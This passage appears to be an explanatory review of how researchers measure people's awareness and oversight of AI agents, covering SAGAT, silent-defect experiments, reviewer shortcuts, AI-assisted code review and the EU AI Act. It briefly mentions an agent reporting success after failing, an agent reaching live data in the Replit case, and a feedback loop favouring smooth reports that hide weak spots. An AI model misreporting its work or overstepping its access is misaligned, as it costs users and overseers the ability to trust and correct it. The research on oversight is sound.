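The most common objective test of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). As *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes it, researchers pause the task, black out the display and ask questions based on Endsley's three levels. They compare the answers with the true state of the system at that moment. Kaber and Endsley used this kind of test when they froze the simulation with the coloured boxes.

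If a researcher paused an agent just before it paid for museum tickets, the questions might be:

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is in the basket? | Two tickets for Sunday and a special exhibition |
| Comprehension | How does the basket differ from your request? | You asked for Saturday and did not ask for the exhibition |
| Projection | What will the agent do next, and could you undo it? | Pay with the stored card, with no refund |

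Participants can't look at the basket, so they have to answer from what they already know. The pause also comes before they have had time to forget or work out the answer from the result.

Some questions have several correct items. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for supervising drones, researchers score them with this formula:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G \cup R|}$$

*G* is the set of true items and *R* is the set of items in the participant's answer. The score is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose an agent has chosen tickets, added an exhibition, opened an account and accepted the museum's terms. A user who names the tickets, the account and a newsletter subscription that doesn't exist scores 0.4, because two items are in both sets and five are in at least one. Missed items and imagined items both lower the score. Answers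 to projection questions score 1 or 0.

*FleetScape* averages the scores for each level separately, which is useful because Endsley and Kiris found that automation mostly affected understanding and left perception intact. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) asked one question per level about each robot vehicle, five times per trial, and combined the answers into a single score of up to 30 points. This score can't distinguish a person who sees everything but understands little from one who understands well but has missed some facts.

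With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, people rate their own awareness instead. They give ten ratings: three for the demands on their attention (*D*), four for the attention they have available (*S*) and three for how well they understand the situation (*U*). The result is:

$$\text{SART} = U - (D - S)$$

Suppose each rating runs from 1 to 7. A user who finds the purchase undemanding (*D* = 4), has plenty of attention to spare (*S* = 20) and feels well informed (*U* = 18) scores 34. That user would give the same ratings if the agent had bought tickets for Sunday instead of Saturday and the user hadn't noticed. An agent that hides its problems could raise the score, because the task would feel simpler.

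Researchers who study agents have mostly used other measures. Confidence ratings have the same weakness as SART, since people can't account for what they failed to notice. Activity logs record that someone opened a file or ran a test, but not what they learned from it. Planted errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test of approval requests, show whether people catch one fault. A person may miss that fault and know everything else the agent did, or may reject the work for an unrelated reason.

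### Asking people about an agent's work

Searches of the literature up to late 2026 found no study that used SAGAT with people supervising a coding or computer-use agent. The closest was *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 54 computer science students answered questions about code they had just submitted.

The students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. The researchers randomly gave half of them a coding agent that edited their files. The other half got a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an older model. The students worked in an adapted version of the platform from *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which lets researchers log what people do and generate questions about each person's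 own code.

The students did not know that questions would follow. After they submitted the game, the researchers hid the code and asked 12 questions of four types:

| Question type | Closest level of awareness |
|---|---|
| Which of these functions or page elements are in your code? | Perception |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | Perception |
| What is the purpose of this piece of your code? | Comprehension |
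| How would the website change if this piece changed? | Projection, but of the program and not of the agent |

Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The gap appeared for every type of question except the last. Among students with the agent, weaker programmers submitted code about as accurate as that of stronger ones but understood less of it, so a teacher or manager who saw only the code could not have told the two groups apart.

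How students reviewed the agent's edits also seemed to matter. The seven who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending another request. The first group also tended to know more about programming beforehand, which may explain some of the difference. But even they scored below the chatbot group's average. This fits Endsley and Kiris's point about passive processing, since reviewing code is more passive than writing it.

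The researchers then had everyone add features to their own game with only the chatbot to help. Students who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started with better code. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code, those students did worse.

A language model wrote most of the wrong answer choices, which could have made the right ones easy to guess. However, two students who tried a sample without seeing the code got only 38% right, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A bigger limitation is that the questions came after the task, so a wrong answer could mean that a student never knew something or had forgotten it. The questions were also about the finished code, so a student might answer them correctly without knowing that the agent had deleted a function and rewritten it along the way.

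*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) relied on people's own judgement of what they understood. In the study, 20 students worked on programming problems with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, and with OpenHands, a coding agent. All used Copilot regularly, and none had used a coding agent. They solved 60% of the problems with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Those who succeeded spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot.

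Afterwards, 55% of the participants said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. This result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and unfamiliarity with the agent could partly explain it. The messages sent to the agent are clearer evidence that some participants lacked basic facts about what had happened, which is a gap in perception. One asked which folder the agent's changes were in, and another asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Having to fix a tool's mistakes also makes users learn the code. Another participant said of Copilot that "it's the bad code and errors that helps me understand".

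People can watch an agent closely and still not remember what it did. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants paid close attention to the agent, but many missed quick actions such as adding an item to a shopping cart. Seven participants could not recall the agent's actions accurately. One mistook a text description of the page's structure for the agent's reasoning and then gave a wrong account of what the agent had done. Participants had more trouble keeping track when they chose to hide the agent's actions or explanations.

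People who can't see the screen have even less information about what their agents do. Blind and low-vision participants in *Morae* (2025) had limited awareness of what an agent was doing. They could review its past actions but wanted clearer feedback while it worked. The agent also sometimes reported success when it had failed.

Researchers can also ask what people know about the agent itself. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a way to score how accurately developers judge what a coding agent has stored in its memory. For an item's content, researchers convert a rating *q* from 1 to 5 into a score of (*q* − 1)/4, so a rating of 4 becomes 0.75. For its scope, or where the item applies, the developer scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A developer who knows exactly what an instruction says but wrongly believes it applies to every project would score 1 for content and 0 for scope. The same method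 would suit standing permissions, which users may remember granting without remembering what they cover.

### Finding defects that nothing reveals

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find silent defects, which are errors that no failed test, warning or visible fault reveals. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several said they only realised they weren't checking properly when something went wrong. One recalled that an invented article in the AI's answer "snapped me out of it".

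The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills do six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing in each task, they had to pass a set of automatic checks, which the researchers told them covered only basic functionality. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task. For another, it had a silent defect that the checks missed. For the third, it visibly failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

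Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Success depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Combine overlapping classes | Also combined classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Left people out of the second class they attended | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
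| Order a waiting list | Kept a person's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

A participant could find any of these defects by reading the code carefully or trying the right example. For the bills, they could enter a charge and an equal refund and check that the total is zero, as it should be. The overall rate of 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often people miss errors in general.

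Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling good work from bad. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases with valid ratings (79%), participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when people had missed the defect and 4.30 when they had fixed it. Programming skill made more of a difference: beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

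### Where the checks went wrong

Most people who missed a defect had checked the code in some way. Dissanayake and colleagues traced each case through the participant's messages, test runs and edits. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check beyond the required one. In 40, they tested something relevant to that task. In 35, their checks produced evidence of the defect, and in 30 they recognised it. They fixed the defect in 26 of those 30 cases, and in two other cases they fixed it in another way.

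These counts also show what happened in the 43 cases where the defect remained:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not resolve it | 4 |

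In 29 of the 43 cases, the participant never tested a specific way the code might be wrong. Some had the agent do the checking. One copied in the instructions and asked the agent to handle edge cases (unusual inputs that a program must still treat correctly). Another asked the agent to write tests and then ran them. Such tests can be useful only if the user knows what they cover. If the agent's code handles refunds incorrectly, its tests may contain the same error.

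The five people who had a wrong output but did not recognise it as evidence of the defect probably had a problem of comprehension. The other cases are harder to assign to a level, because the researchers did not ask participants what they thought the code did. Someone might have read and understood the faulty line but forgotten the requirement it broke. The counts also depend on how the researchers interpreted people's actions. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first on 75% of it.

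People who resolved a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. They spent a larger share of that time not typing (62% compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking, and they didn't type faster or move the cursor more. A company that judged oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes would overlook some of its most careful reviewers. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would find a defect either.

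Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was a better way to tell whether they had caught the defect than asking how confident they were. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 when people caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The ratings were most informative when the researchers compared them with the same person's ratings for other tasks, since people use such scales differently.

### After a visible failure

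A visible failure might make people more careful for a while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may have been enough to make people relax again. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive but not conclusive, because only six people contributed the 11 cases.

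The contrast also calls for caution because participants who had not yet seen a failure in the same round resolved about 39% of silent defects, only modestly below the 50% resolved right after a failure. Most of the contrast comes from the very low rate in the group of six. Every participant had also seen a failure in the first round, so nobody worked without a warning in the second.

The improvement between rounds is better supported. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91% of cases), but recognised the defect more often in the second (54% of cases, up from 31%). This suggests that people needed better checks more than additional ones.

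Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the second round, and one said this made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". Users of ordinary agents seldom get such a report. They also have less reason to be suspicious than these participants, whose agent produced faulty code in two tasks out of three. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more carefully if the result mattered. Even after participants saw their results, their confidence on tasks with silent defects barely changed, averaging 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

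### How experienced developers check

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed in July and August 2025 were more practised than most participants in these experiments. All but one used agents several times a week for professional work. They described four forms of oversight:

| Form of oversight | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Before giving the agent a task | Listing things the agent must never delete |
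| Planning together | Before the agent starts work | Agreeing on a design or splitting up a large task |
| Monitoring | While the agent works | Reading its stated reasons and stopping it if it drifts |
| Review | After the agent finishes | Reading the changes and running tests |

Participants rarely monitored agents in real time. They gave the agents small tasks that ended quickly, so they could usually wait for the result. Some relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Participants talked most about reviewing finished work, which they found difficult because they hadn't written it. One developer described their understanding of the agent's code as "very surface level" and had spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. Another said they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something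 else.

Dhanorkar and Passi identified four shortcuts that developers used to make reviewing manageable. A silent defect can get past all of them.

| Shortcut | Why it saves effort | How a defect can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the plan as a faithful account of the work | A plan is much shorter than the code | A plan to "combine overlapping classes" doesn't say what happens to back-to-back ones |
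| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Test results are quick to read | The tests may not cover the requirement that the code breaks |
| Skim the output, summaries or function names | The reader can cover a lot of material | One extra character in a comparison doesn't stand out |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | The developer doesn't have to learn the subject first | The developer may not recognise an error even after reading it |

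One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". The developer perceived all of the code but may not have been able to judge what it meant.

The participants didn't use shortcuts for everything. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues might make decisions based on how well he understood it. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and Passi see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read, not as laziness. That seems fair, since fully understanding a throwaway prototype would waste effort. But people may not notice when a shortcut is no longer good enough, and the confident mistakes in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggest that they often don't.

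The interviews show what developers say they do, but not how often their methods work. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, because developers at other companies were often reluctant to discuss confidential work. The twelve belonged to different teams, and the other five described similar experiences. But most participants worked at companies with generous AI budgets, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks. People who let agents run for hours may have to oversee them differently.

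### What people hand over and take back

Trust is another imperfect guide to how closely people check an AI system. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people reviewed an AI's answers to seven questions about short videos (392 trials). After each answer, they rated their trust in the system and said how they would use it for a similar task in future. They said they would check its output in 59% of trials, reject its help in 29% and delegate the task fully in 12%.

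In 79% of the trials in which people trusted the system highly, they still preferred to check its output or do without it. People were more willing to delegate when they trusted the system more than they usually did. The odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose by about 22% with each successive task, even after adjusting for trust. People may have become used to the system or tired, and the study can't separate these explanations.

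These choices had no consequences, because nobody handed over a task. Saying that one would check takes no effort, and checking may not be enough to find defects. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants did extra checks in 92% of cases with a silent defect and still missed most of the defects.

Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose recording what people do during real work, in what they call enacted delegation traces. They write the trace of a task *t* as:

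$$D_t = \langle s_t, o_t, r_t \rangle$$

Here *s* is the scope of what the person delegates, *o* is how they check the work afterwards, and *r* is how they take back control if something goes wrong. For example, a user might give an agent the whole museum purchase, look at the basket once and change Sunday to Saturday before payment. By this measure, that user could be overseeing the agent better than someone who delegates only the search for a date and accepts the result without looking. The researchers would also record time pressure, how competent the person thinks the AI is, and what is at stake, because the same behaviour can mean different things in different conditions.

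Nobody has put the proposal into practice yet. Its most useful part may be the record of people taking back control, since a user who corrects the date has almost certainly noticed it. But as with Anthropic's figures on interruptions, the lack of an intervention doesn't show whether the user was paying attention. To find out, researchers would need to know what the agent did and ask users what they knew about it. The record of checking has a similar weakness, because software can log little of what a person does while reading and thinking.

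### Which levels the studies tested

The table separates what researchers measured from what they could only infer about awareness.

| Source | What the researchers measured | What they could only infer |
|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | Recall of the finished code (level 1), its purpose (level 2) and the effect of changing it (closest to level 3) | What people knew while the agent was working |
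| Dissanayake and colleagues | Whether people resolved a planted defect | Perception and comprehension (levels 1 and 2), from people's checks and messages |
| Chen and colleagues | People's ratings of their own understanding | Actual comprehension (level 2) |
| *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* | How people recalled the agent's actions (level 1) | Whether they understood what those actions meant (level 2) |
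| Dhanorkar and Passi | Developers' descriptions of their own oversight | Awareness at every level |
| Chiatti and colleagues | Trust and intended delegation | How people would oversee an AI in real work |

None of these researchers asked people to predict what the agent would do next, so projection of an agent's behaviour remains untested. This is a serious gap for computer-use agents, because a user has to foresee a payment to prevent it. People can often undo a mistake in code, so understanding what the agent has already done may matter more there.

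SAGAT would be fairly easy to use with agents. A researcher could pause the agent at random moments, ask the user what it had done, and check most of the answers against the software's record. To test projection, the researcher could ask the user to predict the agent's next steps, then let the agent continue and compare its actions with the prediction.

The method needs some adjustment for people who leave an agent to work alone, because a pause while they are answering e-mail would mostly confirm that they aren't watching. Researchers could instead question them when they return, before they see the agent's summary, and again after they have read it. Comparing the two sets of answers would show how much people learned from the summary and whether they also came to believe anything false.

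## Can interface design alone keep people aware?

A clear on-screen warning only helps a user who has the time, energy and knowledge to act on it. Most experiments with agents last no more than a few hours, so they reveal little about someone who supervises agents all day for a year. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that such a person gradually gets worse at supervising, and that better interfaces can't fully prevent this.

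### How supervising could weaken supervisors

According to Mitchell and colleagues, people have to oversee agents while the agents are working, because developers can't test every possible sequence of actions in advance and people who check only the output miss errors. But Mitchell and colleagues also write that "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer has to follow the agent's plan, judge each request as an expert would and foresee its consequences, usually while doing something else. Under that load, people judge quickly and approve requests out of habit. They also lose practice at the work they have to judge, as Bainbridge warned.

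The phrase covers both reviewer fatigue, which may pass by the next morning, and loss of skill, which won't. Loss of skill comes more from delegating the work than from overseeing it, since someone who carefully reads an agent's code may learn from it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers train language models partly on how people respond to them, and may treat an approval as a sign of good work. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong, and users always accept correct work. If the agent points out weak spots in its reports, users reject 60 of the bad results and accept 94% of the work overall. If it describes the same work smoothly and confidently, they reject only 10 and accept 99%. Training that rewards acceptance will favour the smooth reports, even though users catch fewer errors and even if no one at the company intends it.

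The evidence is stronger for some steps of the argument than for others.

| Step | Evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Users stop examining requests closely | Reports of approval fatigue, and Dhanorkar and Passi's interviews about developers' shortcuts | Close oversight will be hard to sustain as agents spread |
| Users lose the skills that oversight needs | Research on students and other users of AI, including brain activity during essay writing | Supervising agents has a similar effect |
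| Users reward work that is easy to accept | Users preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them too readily | Users will respond to agents' reports in the same way |
| Training makes agents harder to oversee | No direct evidence, and they call the loop "potential" | The whole step |

The second step matters most for the claim about long-term decline. The essay study found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote with a language model, but this doesn't show they became worse at checking an agent's code. A direct test would measure how many errors people catch before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues don't describe such a study.

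### Remedies beyond the screen

Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are interface features, and others are rules for the organisations that use agents. They drew most of these remedies from earlier research and did not test them on people supervising agents. The examples below are invented.

Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's. For example, before a coding agent shows its diagnosis of a crash, the interface could ask the developer where they would look first. People tend to agree with an answer they see before forming their own, and a developer who suspected the payments code has a reason to question a diagnosis that points to the calendar code. Answering first also keeps the developer doing some of the active thinking that automation removes. This would be tedious for every small repair, so it suits decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

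An agent could also finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review. If it has to rename a customer field in 30 files, it can make the changes in a separate copy and show them together. The reviewer sees one request instead of 30 and can more easily spot any file that the agent treated differently. However, an early misunderstanding may affect all the changes before anyone sees it.

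Planting known errors tests whether reviewers are still paying attention. A company could occasionally edit a coding agent's change to a billing program so that the program ignores refunds, then remove the error before the code goes live. A reviewer who misses it might need a break, different work or more training. The company would need many such tests before judging anyone, because a reviewer who catches half of planted errors on average will catch at least seven in a set of ten about 17% of the time. Companies can test the agent in a similar way, for instance by asking it to summarise a deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't.

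Rotating reviewers gives them a rest. An employee who checks an agent's refunds to customers could swap every two hours with a colleague who handles refunds by hand. This works best with short, separate cases. In a long coding task, each new reviewer would first have to understand the work so far, as the operators Bainbridge described did by coming in before their shift.

Practising without the agent is meant to preserve the user's skills. A developer might fix one bug a week by hand, which takes longer but keeps them familiar with the code. An employer who sets output targets would have to allow for the extra time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage careful review.

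They also acknowledge drawbacks. Users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company that adds friction to its product risks losing them to a competitor. Measuring how long people spend on a review, or how often they refuse an action, is workplace surveillance, and an employer could reuse the data to evaluate staff. People may also adapt to the measure, for example by leaving the review window open when they know the company tracks review time. Mitchell and colleagues leave open how best to weigh these problems against the benefits.

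### The effort of checking

People may not notice how much effort it takes to work with AI. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read pieces of Java code, half of them with help from the chatbot Gemini. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and the students pressed a button in response. Slower responses indicate that the main task is using more of a person's mental capacity.

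The students responded 11.2% more slowly with the chatbot but did not rate the work as more demanding. They also responded 6.9% more slowly during the quiz that followed, when they no longer had the chatbot. Most quiz scores were near the maximum with or without the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether it improved understanding of harder code. The students were novices using a chatbot to explain code, and the effort of supervising an agent may be different.

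*When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared coding without AI to three ways of using the same language model. Sixty people did three Python tasks. AI help reduced their workload, made them faster and improved their code, but checking and repairing its suggestions took effort. The researchers estimated this "verification load" from failures, pauses, rewriting, switching between activities and the time before the code first compiled. It statistically accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue from task to task. The measure is indirect, since people also pause and fail when a problem is hard. The tasks mostly took place in a single session, so the results support the claim that checking is tiring but can't show a lasting loss of skill.

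### More code for each reviewer

Checking can also become a problem for a whole company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before merging it into the program.

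The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company relied increasingly on automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
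| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by people without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A clearer screen might speed up each review, but the company had chosen a target that increased the work without a matching increase in reviewers.

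The share of the company's pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly, though it should have risen if people were simply approving worse and worse code. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. He, Agarwal and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they give several reasons for caution. The number of reverts per developer still rose 1.4 times, and their share fell because all pull requests rose 1.8 times. Reverts also miss some defects, and someone has to notice a fault before undoing it.

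These figures are evidence against a simple decline. The automated reviewers may have caught many faults, or the agents' code may have been good enough to need less attention. But the study measured what happened to the code, not what the staff knew about it, and a program can keep working while fewer people understand why it works.

Human reviewers are also commenting less on code elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. AI authorship by itself therefore explains little of the decline, unless much of the AI-written code went undetected. Comment counts also don't measure how carefully people read code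 they didn't comment on.

### Will people adapt, or agents improve?

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections: people will adapt, better tools will suffice, and better-aligned agents (ones that more reliably do what people want) will need less watching. A simple formula helps to compare them:

$$\text{Expected loss} = p \times (1 - d) \times H$$

Here *p* is the chance that the agent makes a serious error, *d* is the chance that the user catches it in time, and *H* is the harm if nobody does. Adaptation and better tools would raise *d*, while better alignment would lower *p*.

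People learned to judge search results, so they may learn to judge agents too. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, and that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts. That difference is smaller for an agent that waits for approval. People can improve, as participants in the silent-defect experiment did after seeing their results, but users seldom get such feedback. Without it, they may adapt by relying on AI more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and by the second survey asking AI first had become settled practice for some.

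Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the case for better tools, since several of their own remedies are tools. But they object that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that a tired person may not read them. The studies of agents support both sides. With Hossain and colleagues' approval screen, people approved far fewer unsafe requests than with a short description, but they still approved about a quarter of them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display made people more confident in answers whose errors they had missed. Better tools are clearly worth having, but they don't give reviewers more time when their workload doubles.

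A better-aligned agent could leave users with fewer serious errors even if they never check its work. Suppose an older agent makes a serious error in 5% of tasks and a careful user catches 80% of those errors, so 1% of tasks still contain one. If a newer agent makes serious errors in only 0.5% of tasks, a user who never checks is left with half as many. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that alignment will remove the need for oversight, and that training on users' preferences may reward the wrong things.

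Somebody has to check a good sample of the agent's work to know that *p* has fallen, because users who have stopped looking will report few errors whether or not it has. People may also give a more reliable agent larger jobs, which raises *H*. Less watching is reasonable for routine work with a measured error rate. It is harder to justify when errors are rare but very costly, or when someone will later have to maintain what the agent built.

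### Limiting what an agent can damage

Designers can also lower *H* directly by restricting what an agent can do, instead of asking the user to watch it more closely. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of misusing a payment card with a 1,000-euro limit, and the user would stop it half the time. If each uncaught error uses up the whole limit, the expected loss is 10 euros. Raising the user's chance of stopping it to 75% cuts the expected loss to 5 euros. Lowering the card's limit to 50 euros instead cuts it to 50 cents, and the limit still caps the loss when the user isn't watching.

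A sandbox lets a coding agent experiment on a copy of a database without touching the live one. Undo lets the user restore earlier files, and narrow permissions might let an agent read a calendar but not send invitations. Such limits would have helped in the Replit case, where the agent could reach live data during work that wasn't supposed to affect it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limiting autonomy, partly to save people's attention for decisions that need it.

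These measures protect against some errors much better than others. Undo can't recall an e-mail, and it depends on someone noticing the problem while there is still a version to restore. A silent defect can pass through a sandbox because the code does nothing forbidden. Someone also has to choose and remember the permissions, which brings back the problem of mode awareness.

Limiting damage makes lapses of attention less harmful without making people more aware. That may be enough for a cheap, refundable museum ticket, but the developers of a program that a hospital will depend on for years also need to know how it works.

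### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this means overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong), interpret outputs, and intervene or override the system.

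The article applies only to high-risk systems, which include the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that screens job applicants is probably high-risk, but one that buys museum tickets is not high-risk just because it is an agent. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for Annex I systems.

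Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. A company that uses an agent to screen applicants could test whether its reviewers can do this by planting a few unjustified rejections and counting how many they catch.
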